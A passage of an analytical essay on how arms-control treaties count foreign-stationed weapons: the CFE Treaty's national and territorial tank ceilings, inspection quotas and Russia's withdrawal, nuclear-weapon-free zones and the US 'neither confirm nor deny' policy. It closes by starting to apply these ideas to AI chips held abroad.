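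If the Americans moved the tank to a permanent storage site in Germany, it would stop counting toward the central zone but would still count toward the American maximum and NATO's 20,000. If they sent it to Italy, it would leave the central zone but remain in the second zone. It would stop counting toward any of these limits if they shipped it back to the United States.

If the owner gave the tank to an ally, it would count toward the ally's maximum instead. When the treaty was signed, the United States had 1,898 tanks more than its maximum. In December 1990 NATO's defence ministers endorsed a plan to pass newer surplus equipment to allies such as Greece and Turkey, which would destroy older equipment in its place. Koulik and Kokoski report that Germany, the Netherlands, the United States and Italy expected to give away more than 2,700 tanks. These transfers did not change the number of tanks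 that NATO as a whole had to destroy.

The SS-23 missiles that the Soviet Union gave to its allies had dropped out of the INF count. A tank given to an ally still counted under the CFE Treaty, because every member of NATO and the Warsaw Pact was a party to it.

The same rule applied to Soviet tanks in eastern Germany and American tanks in Bavaria. Germany had united in October 1990 as a NATO member, but the Soviet tanks there still counted toward the Soviet maximum and the Warsaw Pact's limits, including its limit for the central zone. The former East German army's tanks now belonged to Germany, so they counted toward NATO's total instead of the Warsaw Pact's, even though they had not crossed a border. Including them, Germany had 7,000 tanks and had to get rid of 2,834.

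### The host's consent

Article IV(5) lets members of an alliance distribute their equipment among the zones, provided that no state stations forces in another without the host's agreement. The US commentary treats this consent requirement as a restatement of customary international law, with exceptions such as enforcement action by the UN Security Council. Its example is that the Soviet Union may not station forces in Hungary without Hungary's permission. Soviet forces were already leaving Hungary when the treaty was signed.

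The clause did not specify how a host had to express its agreement, or what happened if the host withdrew it. The revised version in OSCE's *Agreement on Adaptation of the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe* (1999) requires "explicit consent", which the host must give in advance and keep in effect. The host expresses this consent through its notifications to the other parties. If a government did not report foreign tanks in its country, the other parties would have reason to suspect that it had not agreed to them. The new clause also covers equipment that is only passing through or taking part in an exercise.

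The new clause is narrower in one respect, because it applies to equipment in the categories the treaty limits, while the 1990 clause covers "conventional armed forces". A foreign garrison with no tanks, heavy vehicles, artillery or combat aircraft could fall outside the new clause even if the host wanted it to leave.

### Who declared the equipment and who received the inspectors

Owners declared their own equipment. The United States had no territory in the area the treaty covered, but in February 1991 it listed 169 "objects of verification", which are units or sites that hold equipment limited by the treaty, such as brigades, military airfields and storage depots. The adapted treaty would have made the host also report the foreign equipment it allowed on its territory, so other parties could have compared the two declarations.

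The treaty's inspection rules also split duties between owner and host. According to FAS's *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Protocol on Inspection*, another part of the US government commentary, the "inspected" state is the one whose territory the inspectors visit, so the United States could never be one. But at sites in Germany with only American equipment, the United States took over that role and led the escort team. At sites with equipment from both countries, each was responsible for its own, and Germany remained responsible for everything else.

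Inspectors could not enter a building that American forces used unless an American representative was on the escort team. So that this rule could not be used to block inspections, the United States had to keep a liaison officer available while inspectors were in the host country.

Each state had to accept a quota of inspections. FAS's *Protocol on Inspection* sets the quota at 20 percent of a state's objects of verification in the treaty's first 120 days, 10 percent a year during the three years of reductions, 20 percent in the 120 days after the reductions, and 15 percent a year from then on. With 169 objects of verification, the United States would have had to accept 33 inspections in the first 120 days.

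An inspection of a declared American unit in Germany counted against the American quota. Without this rule, a country that hosted many foreign units could have used up its own quota on them, and its own army would have escaped inspection. In a hypothetical example from the US commentary, Germany has 300 objects of verification and four of its allies have 50 each on German territory, for a total of 500. In the first 120 days, inspectors may make up to 100 visits in Germany, 60 counted against Germany's quota and ten against each ally's. They cannot concentrate on American units, because each ally's share of the visits may not exceed its share of the objects.

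The rule was different for undeclared areas. A party could request a "challenge inspection" of any area up to 65 square kilometres outside the declared sites. The host could refuse, but then had to give all reasonable assurance that the area contained no limited equipment. If the host agreed, the inspection counted against its quota, even if the inspectors examined a building that belonged to the Americans. In the commentary's example, Germany could face up to 15 challenge inspections, each using up one of its 60 ordinary inspections.

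Counting challenge inspections against the host's quota made sense because they target a place rather than a declared unit. Before they arrive, inspectors may not know whether the place holds any equipment or who owns it, but they know which state's territory they are inspecting.

Dunay and Zellner's *The Adaptation of the CFE Treaty* reports that by 1999 the parties had carried out almost 4,000 inspections and removed more than 60,000 major weapons.

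### The division of the Soviet quota

The Soviet Union broke up before the CFE Treaty entered into force. On 15 May 1992 its successors signed an agreement in Tashkent that divided the Soviet quota among them. All of the new states intended to keep conventional armies, so each needed its own limit rather than a joint ceiling like the one START I set for strategic nuclear arms.

The national ceilings in the adapted treaty show roughly how they divided the tanks:

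| State | Battle tanks, 1999 |
|---|---|
| Russia | 6,350 |
| Ukraine | 4,080 |
| Belarus | 1,800 |
| Armenia, Azerbaijan and Georgia | 220 each |
| Moldova | 210 |
| Kazakhstan (only the part west of the Ural River) | 50 |

These figures add up to 13,150, the old Soviet maximum. The shares had changed slightly by then. Dunay and Zellner report that Russia gave up 385 items of all types in the adaptation talks, mainly for Kazakhstan's benefit.

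The break-up of the Soviet Union also turned some Russian forces into stationed forces without moving them. A Soviet tank in Georgia had been on its owner's territory, but if Russia kept it there after 1991, it was a foreign tank that needed Georgia's agreement. The parties relaxed the flank limits at their first Review Conference in 1996, but Dunay and Zellner judge that this did not adequately solve the problem of Russian equipment in other flank states.

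### Why the alliance limits stopped working

The 1990 treaty listed the members of each group by name, and the lists did not change when the Warsaw Pact dissolved in 1991. When Poland, the Czech Republic and Hungary joined NATO in 1999, their equipment still counted toward the Eastern total. Their combined quota was 3,522 tanks, and NATO had originally assigned 19,142 to its own members, so the enlarged alliance could have had 22,664 tanks without breaking the Western group's limit of 20,000.

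Russia argued that enlarging NATO before modernising the treaty would violate it, but NATO denied that the two were legally connected. When talks on adapting the treaty began in January 1997, Russia wanted a limit on NATO as a whole and a ban on stationing foreign forces in the new member states. It gave up both demands that July and accepted NATO's largely German proposal for national and territorial ceilings.

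A ban would have been simpler to verify, because any foreign tank in Poland would have broken it. But it would have given Poland fewer rights than Germany, and the new members did not want second-class status. A territorial ceiling applies the same rule to every country, although the numbers can differ. NATO members also offered lower national ceilings. The American ceiling for tanks, for instance, fell from 4,006 to 1,812, and NATO's reductions totaled about 11,000 items.

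### National and territorial ceilings

Under the adapted treaty, the American tank in Bavaria would count toward the US national ceiling of 1,812 tanks, which limits what the United States owns anywhere in the treaty area. It would also count toward Germany's territorial ceiling of 4,704, which covers both German and foreign tanks. It would not count toward Germany's national ceiling of 3,444.

Each tank thus counts toward two ceilings, one on the tanks a country owns in the treaty area and one on the tanks located in a country's territory. A German tank in Germany would count once toward each of Germany's ceilings. The United States and Canada have no territorial ceilings because they have no territory in the treaty area. The same pair of ceilings could apply to AI chips that a company from one country owns in another.

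Territorial ceilings covered tanks, armoured combat vehicles and artillery. Combat aircraft and attack helicopters had only national ceilings, so an American fighter in Germany would have counted only toward the American ceiling.

| State | National ceiling (tanks) | Territorial ceiling (tanks) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | 3,444 | 4,704 | 1,260 |
| Italy | 1,267 | 1,642 | 375 |
| Netherlands | 520 | 809 | 289 |
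| Belgium | 300 | 544 | 244 |
| Luxembourg | 0 | 143 | 143 |
| Poland | 1,730 | 1,730 | 0 |
| Georgia | 220 | 220 | 0 |
| Moldova | 210 | 210 | 0 |

The difference is the number of foreign tanks that a country could host while keeping its full national quota at home. Germany would have had room for 1,260, so the United States could not have kept all of its 1,812 tanks there unless Germany kept fewer of its own at home. The difference was zero in every former Warsaw Pact country and every Soviet successor state. Poland could still have hosted 200 American tanks, but only by keeping at least 200 fewer of its own at home. Russia did not get its stationing ban, but NATO could not have permanently added forces in Poland beyond what Poland was already allowed.

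The next table shows what happens to the American tank in Bavaria under each version of the treaty.

| Event | 1990 treaty | Adapted treaty |
|---|---|---|
| The tank moves permanently to Poland | No count changes, because both countries are in the central zone | It leaves Germany's territorial total and joins Poland's |
| The United States sells it to Germany | It moves from the American total to the German one | It moves from the American national total to the German one, and Germany's territorial total stays the same |
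| It returns to the United States | It leaves every count | It leaves every count |

In any five-year period, a state could raise its territorial ceiling for tanks by up to 40 tanks or 20 percent, whichever was greater, but never by more than 150 tanks. Another state had to lower its own ceiling by the same amount. A larger increase needed the consent of every state in the treaty. Equipment did not count toward the host's territorial ceiling if it was on a peace operation under a UN or OSCE decision, or if it was in transit and spent no more than 21 days in any one country and 42 days in all the countries on its route.

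### Temporary deployments

Strict territorial ceilings would have prevented NATO from reinforcing a threatened member. The 1990 treaty already had an exception of this kind for the flank, where an alliance could temporarily exceed its limits by 459 tanks, with no more than 153 of them in any one country. The adapted treaty reused these numbers and applied them to individual states:

| Type of deployment | Tanks | Armoured combat vehicles | Artillery |
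|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 153 | 241 | 140 |
| Exceptional | 459 | 723 | 420 |

A basic deployment is roughly one brigade's equipment. Flank states such as Norway, Turkey, Georgia and Moldova could host only basic deployments. The number of tanks allowed in Poland could have risen from 1,730 to 1,883 for a basic deployment, or to 2,189 for an exceptional one.

The United States wanted these allowances to be generous, while Germany worried that they would cancel out the stability that territorial ceilings were meant to provide. The American view largely prevailed within NATO. In July 1998 the Russian admiral Kuznetsov calculated that if NATO used every kind of flexibility it had proposed, it could add up to 1,799 tanks in Poland, the Czech Republic and Hungary.

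Russia accepted the allowances in March 1999 in return for lower ceilings in the countries concerned. Poland, the Czech Republic, Hungary and Slovakia agreed to reduce their territorial ceilings by a total of 1,700 items by the end of 2002 or 2003. Those four, together with Germany, Belarus and Ukraine, also promised not to raise theirs. Dunay and Zellner estimate that these concessions offset a little more than half of the extra forces the allowances permitted.

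The main weakness was that nobody defined "temporary". A military exercise that kept a country above its ceiling for more than 42 days became a temporary deployment, which could last indefinitely. The states involved had to explain the deployment and update their explanation every two months. An exceptional deployment also triggered a conference of all parties within seven days, where the host and the owner of the forces had to give their reasons, but the conference could not order a withdrawal. A government could therefore have kept a brigade in Poland for years and called it temporary, as long as it kept defending this in public.

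### Russian forces in Moldova and Georgia

The parties signed the adapted treaty in Istanbul on 19 November 1999. Russia also agreed there to withdraw from Moldova and to reduce its troops and equipment in Georgia. In return, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, Russia could put far more equipment in the Caucasus than the original treaty had allowed.

A Russian tank in Moldova would have been easy to count. It would have counted toward both Russia's national ceiling and Moldova's territorial ceiling of 210 tanks. The dispute was over whether Russia could keep forces there at all.

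The adapted treaty could enter into force only when all 30 parties had ratified it. Russia, Belarus and Kazakhstan did so. Ukraine also ratified it but did not deposit its ratification document with the Netherlands, which kept the treaty's official records. NATO's members refused to ratify until Russia had left the Transdnestr region of Moldova and the Gudauta base in Abkhazia, a separatist region of Georgia. Meanwhile, the original 1990 treaty stayed in force, with its outdated alliance limits.

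Russia replied that its promises in Istanbul were political and concerned its relations with Moldova and Georgia, not with NATO. It called the link to ratification "illegitimate" and "invented". The adapted treaty's preamble supports part of this argument, since it refers to statements by certain parties about their "political commitments". But Russia's forces would have been a problem even without the Istanbul promises, because Article IV(5) of the original treaty, which was legally binding, already required the host's agreement. NATO governments also had no obligation to ratify a treaty they considered premature.

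Because Russian forces were still in Moldova and Georgia, NATO members refused to ratify the adapted treaty. This left the two countries without a stronger rule, which would have required Russia to have their explicit and continuing consent for any equipment limited by the treaty on their territory. NATO could answer that ratification was its main leverage, and that a consent rule would have helped little if Russia broke it from the first day. The rule also would not have covered Russian soldiers without heavy weapons, who were covered by Russia's promise to leave Moldova.

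### Suspension, withdrawal and NATO's response

Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania were not parties to the treaty when they joined NATO, and the delay kept them out because they could accede only once the adapted treaty entered into force. The existing treaty applies only to the territory of its parties, so an American tank in Estonia would apparently not have counted toward any limit. Russia had a reasonable complaint about this gap on its border, although it could have removed the main obstacle to closing it by withdrawing its forces from Moldova and Georgia.

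At the Review Conference in 2006, Russia proposed bringing the adapted treaty into force before the end of 2007, and NATO's members rejected the plan. In June 2007 Russia called an extraordinary conference. Russia asked for lower NATO ceilings to compensate for enlargement and for the Baltic states to join the treaty quickly. It also objected to planned American bases in Bulgaria and Romania. The conference did not resolve the dispute.

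On 14 July 2007 Russia announced that it would suspend the original treaty after 150 days. The lower house of its parliament approved the suspension by 418 votes to 0. In December Russia stopped providing data and admitting inspectors. NATO's members said they still considered themselves bound. Russia's war with Georgia in August 2008 made a compromise harder, because NATO governments were even less willing to ratify the adapted treaty while Russian forces were in Georgia.

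NATO did not respond in kind until November 2011, when the United States announced that it, its NATO allies, Moldova and Georgia would stop carrying out certain obligations toward Russia. According to NTI, the United States continued to observe the treaty's numerical limits and to apply the treaty toward all other parties. The response therefore denied Russia some of the treaty's benefits without starting a build-up. At the Review Conference that September, several states had again complained that foreign forces were on their territory without their free consent.

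In March 2015 Russia also left the Joint Consultative Group, where the parties discussed disputes about the treaty. It began formally withdrawing from the treaty in May 2023 and finished that November. NATO's members then suspended their own participation, which NTI dates to 7 December. The treaty has no end date and formally still exists, but NATO no longer has to observe its limit of 7,500 active tanks in the central zone, which includes Germany and Poland.

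## Nuclear-weapon-free zones and the policy of neither confirming nor denying

The CFE Treaty limited the number of tanks for each country, so it needed rules for whose tanks counted toward each limit. A nuclear-weapon-free zone allows no nuclear weapons on any member's territory, regardless of who owns them, guards them or can fire them. An American bomb in Mexico would break the rule just as a Russian bomb or one built by Mexico would. Checking compliance therefore only requires establishing whether a weapon is there, but the nuclear powers generally refuse to disclose this.

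### A territorial limit of zero

Five treaties create nuclear-weapon-free zones, and together they cover 115 states and the whole southern hemisphere, according to Article 36 (2014), a British disarmament group. The Treaty of Tlatelolco was the model for the others. It obliges each member to "prohibit and prevent" the receipt, storage, installation, deployment and "any form of possession" of nuclear weapons in its territory (*Treaty for the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons in Latin America*, 1967, University of Minnesota Human Rights Library). The ban applies whether the member or someone else has the weapon.

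This rule avoids most of the dispute over NATO's nuclear sharing. If Belgium belonged to a zone like Tlatelolco's, it would break the treaty by hosting the American bombs on its territory, however one defined "transfer" or "control".

A treaty that bans nuclear weapons from a region must still define what counts as one. The Treaty of Tlatelolco and the South Pacific's Treaty of Rarotonga both exclude from their definitions any means of delivery that can be separated from the weapon, so a bomber without bombs may stay on a member's airfield for as long as the member allows. The treaties must also settle how long a weapon has to stay before it counts as present.

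| Treaty | What the host must keep out | Visits and transit | Protocol against nuclear attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tlatelolco (Latin America and the Caribbean, 1967) | Receipt, storage, installation, deployment and any form of possession | The treaty is silent, and each state decides | All five recognised nuclear powers have ratified it |
| Rarotonga (South Pacific, 1985) | Stationing, including transport on land or inland waters | Each state decides | The United States has signed but not ratified |
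| Bangkok (Southeast Asia, 1995) | Stationing, possession or control by other states | Each state decides | None of the five had signed by May 2025 |
| Pelindaba (Africa, 1996) | Stationing, including transport on land or inland waters | Each state decides | The United States has signed but not ratified |
| Semipalatinsk (Central Asia, 2006) | Stationing, storage and use | Each state decides, even for transit by land | The United States has signed but not ratified |

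All five nuclear-weapon-free zone treaties ban stationing but let members temporarily admit nuclear-armed ships and aircraft. Under the *1985 South Pacific Nuclear Free Zone Treaty* (Centre for International Law, 1985), a warhead on a lorry in Queensland counts as stationed, but the same warhead on a ship visiting Brisbane does not.

The Soviet Union challenged this exception in Latin America when it signed a protocol to Tlatelolco in May 1978, declaring that allowing nuclear weapons to pass through in any form would be incompatible with a member's duties. American officials replied that the negotiators had explicitly rejected a ban on transit, according to the U.S. Department of State's *Telegram From the Department of State to the Embassies* in London and Paris. Moscow ratified the protocol that December without repeating its objection. The American reading has prevailed in practice, although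 it falls short of the aim Moscow had quoted from the preamble, a Latin America "completely free" of nuclear weapons.

None of the treaties sets a maximum length for a visit. Scappatura and Tanter (2026), in *Performing Fealty in a Nuclear Alliance*, write that Australia had "visit" left undefined in the Rarotonga treaty to protect its military cooperation with the United States. The lack of a limit matters more now because the United States is preparing to rotate up to six B-52 bombers through Tindal, an air base in northern Australia. Each bomber would eventually leave, but there could be bombers at the base all year. If they carried nuclear weapons, Australia could call every rotation a visit, much as the United States used to say that its submarines only operated from Holy Loch.

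### The protocols for nuclear-armed states

Zone treaties bind only their members, so each treaty has protocols for outside powers to sign. In the main protocol, a nuclear-armed state promises not to use or threaten to use nuclear weapons against members. The Treaty of Rarotonga's version, in the Centre for International Law's *1986 Protocol 2 to the South Pacific Nuclear Free Zone Treaty* (1986), adds a promise not to contribute to any act by which a member violates the treaty. If Fiji let a nuclear power store a bomb there, Fiji would therefore break the treaty, and the bomb's owner would break the protocol if it had ratified it.

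Other protocols extend the ban to territories that outside powers govern inside a zone. France, the Netherlands, Britain and the United States have accepted this for their Latin American and Caribbean territories, according to NTI's *Tlatelolco Treaty*. But several of the powers attached declarations that interpret their promises, and in 2022 the zone's members again asked them to review or withdraw these declarations.

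None of the five powers has signed the Bangkok protocol, according to the United Nations' *Protocols to the Nuclear-Weapon-Free-Zone Treaties*. One obstacle is the area it covers, which includes the zone members' continental shelves and exclusive economic zones and can extend 200 nautical miles or more from the coast. The protocol would bar its signatories from using nuclear weapons inside that area, so their submarines could not launch one from there, even at a target thousands of kilometres outside it.

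### Eastern Germany and the ban treaty

Article 5 of the 1990 treaty that settled the international status of united Germany forbids anyone to station or deploy foreign troops, nuclear weapons or their carriers in the former East Germany and Berlin once Soviet forces had left. They left in 1994. The article exempts aircraft and other systems that could carry nuclear weapons but have only a conventional role there. Under an agreed minute, the German government decides what "deployed" means, in a reasonable and responsible way. American nuclear bombs can stay at Büchel because it is in western Germany.

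Article 1(1)(g) of the 2017 Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons forbids each party to allow "any stationing, installation or deployment" of nuclear weapons in its territory or anywhere else under its jurisdiction or control. A host can join while the weapons are still there but must have them removed within 90 days, a deadline the parties set in 2022. No state that hosts American or Russian nuclear weapons has joined. The treaty does not mention transit, so a party that admits a nuclear-armed ship for three days can argue that it has allowed no deployment.

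### What the policy requires of a host

*Neither confirm nor deny* is the policy of refusing to say whether nuclear weapons are present at a given place or on a given ship. Other nuclear powers have similar policies, but the American one is the best documented. A 2006 US Navy instruction, quoted in Kristensen's *The Neither Confirm Nor Deny Policy* (2006), forbids personnel to reveal "any information, rumor, or speculation" about the presence or absence of nuclear weapons on a specific ship, station or aircraft. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Exceptions to the “No Comment” Rule on Nuclear Weapons*, Pentagon officials must give the standard answer even when everybody thinks they know where the weapons are. After a nuclear accident in the United States, however, they must tell the public whether weapons are present.

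The official reasons for neither confirming nor denying are military. An enemy that doesn't know which ships carry nuclear weapons has to treat all of them as if they did, and a saboteur can't choose a target as easily. The policy works only if the navy applies it to every ship. If ten ships visited foreign ports and the navy said that seven carried no nuclear weapons, its refusal to comment on the other three would reveal that they did.

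The political reasons seem to have come first. *In Warming US-NZ Relations, Outdated Nuclear Policy Remains Unnecessary Irritant* (Kristensen 2012) traces the policy to the 1950s, when the United States wanted to avoid anti-nuclear demonstrations during port visits in Europe. Kristensen argues that its main aim was always access to foreign ports, whatever the host's nuclear policy. Morton Halperin, a former Pentagon official, told Congress that the policy let Washington "consort with foreign governments to fool their own people". Both men are critics of the policy, but the record of visits to countries with nuclear bans supports them.

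A host that bans nuclear weapons cannot easily check for itself whether the ban is being followed. Tlatelolco members must report twice a year that no prohibited activity has taken place in their territory, and the original treaty gave inspectors "full and free access" to suspicious places. That access would let them enter a warehouse but not board a visiting warship, which is immune from the host's jurisdiction under international law. A member's report could be accurate even with a nuclear-armed ship in its harbour, because the treaty does not prohibit such visits.

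Countries whose own bans also cover visits have a harder problem. To show that it is enforcing the ban, the government has to say that a visiting American ship carries no nuclear weapons, but American policy requires the government to keep quiet about whatever it knows. It can either turn the ship away or admit it and ask citizens to assume that it complies with the ban.

### New Zealand and the USS Buchanan

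New Zealand's Labour Party came to power under David Lange in 1984, promising to keep nuclear weapons out of the country's ports. The United States then asked to send the USS Buchanan, a destroyer that could carry nuclear anti-submarine rockets. New Zealand asked for a ship that could not carry nuclear weapons, which would have let it keep the ban without asking what any ship carried. Washington refused, and in early 1985 Lange's government turned the Buchanan away. Kristensen thinks Washington refused because a visit by such a ship would not have tested whether New Zealand accepted the policy of neither confirming nor denying.

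The United States cut back intelligence sharing with New Zealand, barred its warships from American ports in the region and suspended the US security commitment to it under ANZUS, the two countries' alliance with Australia. The United States was trying to deter other allies from adopting similar bans. Leslie Gelb, a former State Department official, wrote at the time that if one ally got away with such a ban, the next would follow.

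New Zealand put its policy into law in 1987. The prime minister may approve a foreign warship's visit only if satisfied that the ship will carry no nuclear weapons when it enters. The law also bans nuclear-powered ships. That ban is much easier to enforce because navies do not hide which ships have reactors.

As Kristensen stresses, the wording of the law does not require the United States to confirm or deny anything. But a press report quoted in *US ship visit and nuclear free NZ*, a post on the New Zealand political blog The Standard, said that in practice the law had always required Washington to drop its policy. Once a prime minister approves a visit, everyone can infer that the New Zealand government believes the ship carries no nuclear weapons, and American officials wanted to prevent that inference.

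The United States treated China better than New Zealand. The Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Bars A-Arms in Its Ports, China Says* reported that, according to Chinese officials, the United States had assured them a visiting destroyer would carry no nuclear weapons. When three American warships called at Qingdao in 1986, the Chinese foreign ministry repeated that it did not admit ships with nuclear weapons, according to a newspaper report from the time in Papers Past, New Zealand's newspaper archive. The American admiral repeated that he could neither confirm nor deny their presence. Both governments could maintain their positions because neither publicly concluded that the ships, having been admitted, carried no nuclear weapons.

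The dispute with New Zealand eased after the United States finished removing tactical nuclear weapons from its surface ships and attack submarines in 1992. A prime minister could then rely on general American policy without knowing anything about a particular ship. In November 2016 the destroyer USS Sampson became the first American warship to visit New Zealand in more than 30 years. New Zealand's law and the American policy of not commenting on individual ships were both still in place.

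### Japan's third principle

In 1967 Prime Minister Eisaku Sato announced that Japan would not possess nuclear weapons, make them or permit their introduction. The third principle is a territorial ban. Most Japanese understood it to cover ships in port, and their governments said it did.

The two governments had already made a secret exception. When they signed their security treaty in 1960, the United States promised to consult Japan before any major change in the equipment of its forces there, and the Japanese government presented this promise as a veto over nuclear weapons. A confidential record from the same month left existing arrangements for ship visits unchanged. In 1963 the American ambassador, Edwin Reischauer, told Foreign Minister Masayoshi Ohira that the United States took "introduction" to mean placing weapons on land, not bringing them into port on a ship. In 1969 Sato and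 President Richard Nixon also signed a secret minute allowing the United States to bring nuclear weapons back to Okinawa in an emergency.

The exception was for ships passing through, but the aircraft carrier USS Midway had its home port at Yokosuka, near Tokyo, from 1973 to 1991. Although it was often at sea, it was not in transit in any ordinary sense. Declassified documents show that in 1972 the State Department recommended removing the carrier's nuclear weapons before it moved there, but the head of the US Navy rejected this as "operationally unacceptable".

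A panel of historians appointed by Japan's foreign minister concluded in 2010 that the Japanese and American governments had reached a tacit agreement on ship visits and had knowingly left their different interpretations unresolved. The policy of neither confirming nor denying made this possible, because Japanese ministers could say that the United States had not asked to bring in nuclear weapons and that there were therefore none, and American officials would not contradict them.

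### Denmark and the weapons at Thule

In December 1957 the Danish prime minister, H. C. Hansen, declared that Denmark would not store nuclear warheads on its soil "under the present circumstances". According to *Den størst mulige fleksibilitet. Dansk atomvåbenpolitik 1956-1960*, a Danish historical study, the foreign ministry expected the position to change and tried to keep the policy flexible. Denmark accepted missiles that could carry nuclear warheads and built storage suitable for those warheads.

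Hansen had already been more accommodating over Greenland, which Denmark governed. In November 1957 the American ambassador asked whether Denmark wished to know if the United States stored nuclear weapons there. Hansen replied in a secret note that the remarks called for no comment from him. The United States took this as consent and kept nuclear weapons at Thule Air Base from 1958 to 1965. The Danish public did not learn of the note until 1995. Hansen's reply would not have met the adapted CFE Treaty's standard of explicit consent.

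American bombers also kept flying over Greenland with nuclear weapons. On 21 January 1968, one carrying four hydrogen bombs crashed near Thule. According to Scappatura and Tanter, the United States then privately assured Denmark, with some caveats, that it would respect the ban on storage and overflight, but refused to say so publicly. Denmark had a better promise than before, but couldn't use it to reassure its citizens because it was private.

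Nuclear-capable American warships made more than 200 port visits to Denmark between 1957 and 1992, according to *Nuclear-Capable U.S. Navy Ship Visits to Denmark*. How many of them carried nuclear weapons is unknown, but a study for Sweden's governing party found that American ships had routinely brought them into Swedish ports despite a ban similar to Denmark's.

On 14 April 1988 the Danish parliament resolved that the government should remind visiting warships of the ban on nuclear weapons, but it did not ask captains to say what they carried. US Secretary of State George Shultz still warned the next day that applying the resolution in a way that conflicted with American policy would undercut NATO's nuclear deterrence. *The 1988 National Election* notes that he issued the statement "at the request of the Danish government", which opposed the resolution and called an election over it, so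 Danish ministers evidently also found the ambiguity about ships' weapons useful.

### Diego Garcia and the edge of the African zone

Diego Garcia, an island in the Indian Ocean, has a large American base. Britain has governed it as part of the Chagos Archipelago, which is claimed by Mauritius, a member of the African nuclear-weapon-free zone. The map attached to the zone's treaty, the Treaty of Pelindaba, includes the archipelago, with a note that this does not prejudge sovereignty. When Britain signed the treaty's protocols in 1996, it said it did not accept the islands' inclusion without its consent. The United States took the same view, and Russia said it would not treat the island as covered while a nuclear power had a base there.

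A territorial rule applies regardless of who owns a weapon, but whether it covers Diego Garcia depends on who has sovereignty over the island. In May 2025 Britain and Mauritius signed a treaty that would recognise Mauritian sovereignty over the Chagos archipelago and let Britain run Diego Garcia for 99 years. Once Mauritius is sovereign there, it will be harder to argue that the zone excludes the island. Even then, Mauritius could allow visits by nuclear-armed submarines and bombers, and the United States would not say whether any had taken place.

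### Finland's new law and the Nordic bans

Belarus dropped its constitutional ban in 2022, and Finland has since relaxed its statutory one. Finland's Nuclear Energy Act of 1987 prohibited importing, making, possessing or detonating nuclear explosives. On 5 March 2026 the government proposed lifting the total ban, which would bring Finland's policy closer to that of its Nordic neighbours, according to Reuters' *Finland to lift full ban on hosting nuclear arms, government says* (2026). Parliament approved the change on 17 June by 125 votes to 61, according to Vesti, a Russian state news service.

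According to Defence Minister Antti Häkkänen in AFP's *Finland to allow nuclear weapons on its soil* (2026), the law would permit anyone to bring in, transport, deliver or possess a nuclear weapon in Finland if this was connected to the country's military defence, and would still forbid it otherwise. He also said that Finland did not plan to host nuclear weapons permanently, according to B.T.'s *Finlands parlament stemmer for at droppe forbud mod atomvåben* (2026). But the exception as he described it depends on why a weapon is in Finland, not how long it stays, so a later government might allow permanent stationing without changing the law. The change also makes it easier for Finland to accept its allies' secrecy. Under a total ban, any nuclear weapon on a visiting aircraft would have been illegal, whereas a government can now decline to comment without implying that someone has broken the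 law.

Denmark has ruled out French nuclear weapons on its soil, while Sweden has reacted positively to French proposals for wider cooperation, according to the Kyiv Post's *Finland to Lift Ban on Nukes as Europe Talks Collective Deterrence*.

### Evidence short of disclosure

Defenders of the policy argue that the ambiguity also benefits the host, which is protected by a fleet whose weapons an enemy cannot locate and does not become a more attractive target whenever an armed ship calls. They add that if one ally could demand an answer, others would have to do the same, and an enemy could soon work out where the weapons were. This was a serious argument in the 1980s, when American ships carried thousands of nuclear weapons. It has been much weaker for surface ships since 1992, because the navy openly states that it does not deploy nuclear weapons on them.

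Washington has also made exceptions without obvious harm. In the early 1980s Australia insisted that B-52s passing through be unarmed, and the United States confirmed publicly that they were. Gareth Evans, an Australian minister, explained in 1986 that Australia did not rely on trust alone. Crews carried no weapons on low-level navigation flights, and the bombers stopped at Darwin without the strict security that the US Air Force always put around nuclear weapons on the ground. A host can look for such signs without boarding an aircraft, but they are most useful at its own airfields and would reveal little about a submarine.

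Australian ministers now ask for less. The chief of the defence force told a Senate hearing in 2009 that Australia did not ask whether visiting ships carried nuclear weapons. Defence Minister Richard Marles said in August 2024 that Australia "will know" if American bombers are nuclear-armed, but the department's top official would not repeat this when a senator asked in December 2025 whether it was right. Scappatura and Tanter conclude that Marles probably meant that Australia has a general understanding of each mission. Even private knowledge would not help the public much. They cite State Department sources as saying that the highest officials of NATO countries could find out whether a ship was nuclear-armed but could not act on it.

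Hosts could also ask for vehicles that cannot carry nuclear weapons, as New Zealand did. Under New START, the United States converted 30 of its B-52s to carry only conventional weapons and gave Russia detailed information on the whole fleet. Published documents describe how to tell the converted aircraft from the 46 that can still carry nuclear weapons. Australia could admit only converted bombers, anyone with a good camera could check that it had done so, and the United States would not have to say what any aircraft was carrying. The military drawback is that the US Air Force could no longer send whichever bomber was available.

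A general statement of compliance is another option. The U.S. Coast Guard's *COMDTINST 5721.1A* authorises a reply to questions about icebreakers in Antarctica that the United States is in "full compliance" with the Antarctic Treaty, without mentioning any particular ship. What a host would learn from such a statement depends on its own ban. The Rarotonga treaty allows nuclear-armed visits, so an American promise to respect it would not reveal whether a bomber at Tindal carries nuclear weapons. New Zealand's law has no such exception, so a promise to respect it would amount to denying that a visiting ship or aircraft is nuclear-armed.

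Radiation detectors could provide physical evidence of whether a ship carries nuclear weapons. In July 1989 American scientists put a detector on a missile launch tube of the Soviet cruiser Slava and detected the nuclear warhead inside. But they needed Soviet permission to board, and an owner that allowed such a test on every visit would in effect be confirming or denying that each ship was armed. Evidence good enough to convince the public that a particular ship is unarmed will also convince an enemy, so evidence about whole classes of ships or aircraft does the owner the least damage.

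That evidence may soon cover fewer vessels. The United States is developing a new nuclear cruise missile for its Virginia-class attack submarines and aims to have it in service by 2034. Larsen and Wirtz (2025), in *Neither Confirm Nor Deny*, ask whether the navy should change its public statements, since it could no longer add that it does not deploy such weapons at sea. Submarines of this class are due to operate in rotation from a base near Perth. Once some of them can carry the missile, Australia will no longer be able to infer from a visiting submarine's type that it carries no nuclear weapons.

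## Who owns, hosts and uses AI chips abroad, and how existing rules count them

Nuclear powers keep the locations of individual weapons secret, while AI chips are commercial goods that researchers can learn a good deal about from company accounts and customs records. But researchers use different evidence to estimate who owns the chips, where they are and who uses them, and the main public datasets do not link the three. Government rules for chips and researchers' draft treaties also combine owner, host and user in different ways.

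### Why chips are a candidate for treaty limits

Companies train the most capable AI models on thousands of specialised chips. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a treaty, led by the United States and China, to limit such training. Scher and colleagues want these limits because they think an AI far more capable than people could cause human extinction. They focus on chips because chips are easier to find and count than algorithms. The usual unit of measurement is Nvidia's H100 chip, and sixteen of them cost about $500,000 in 2025.

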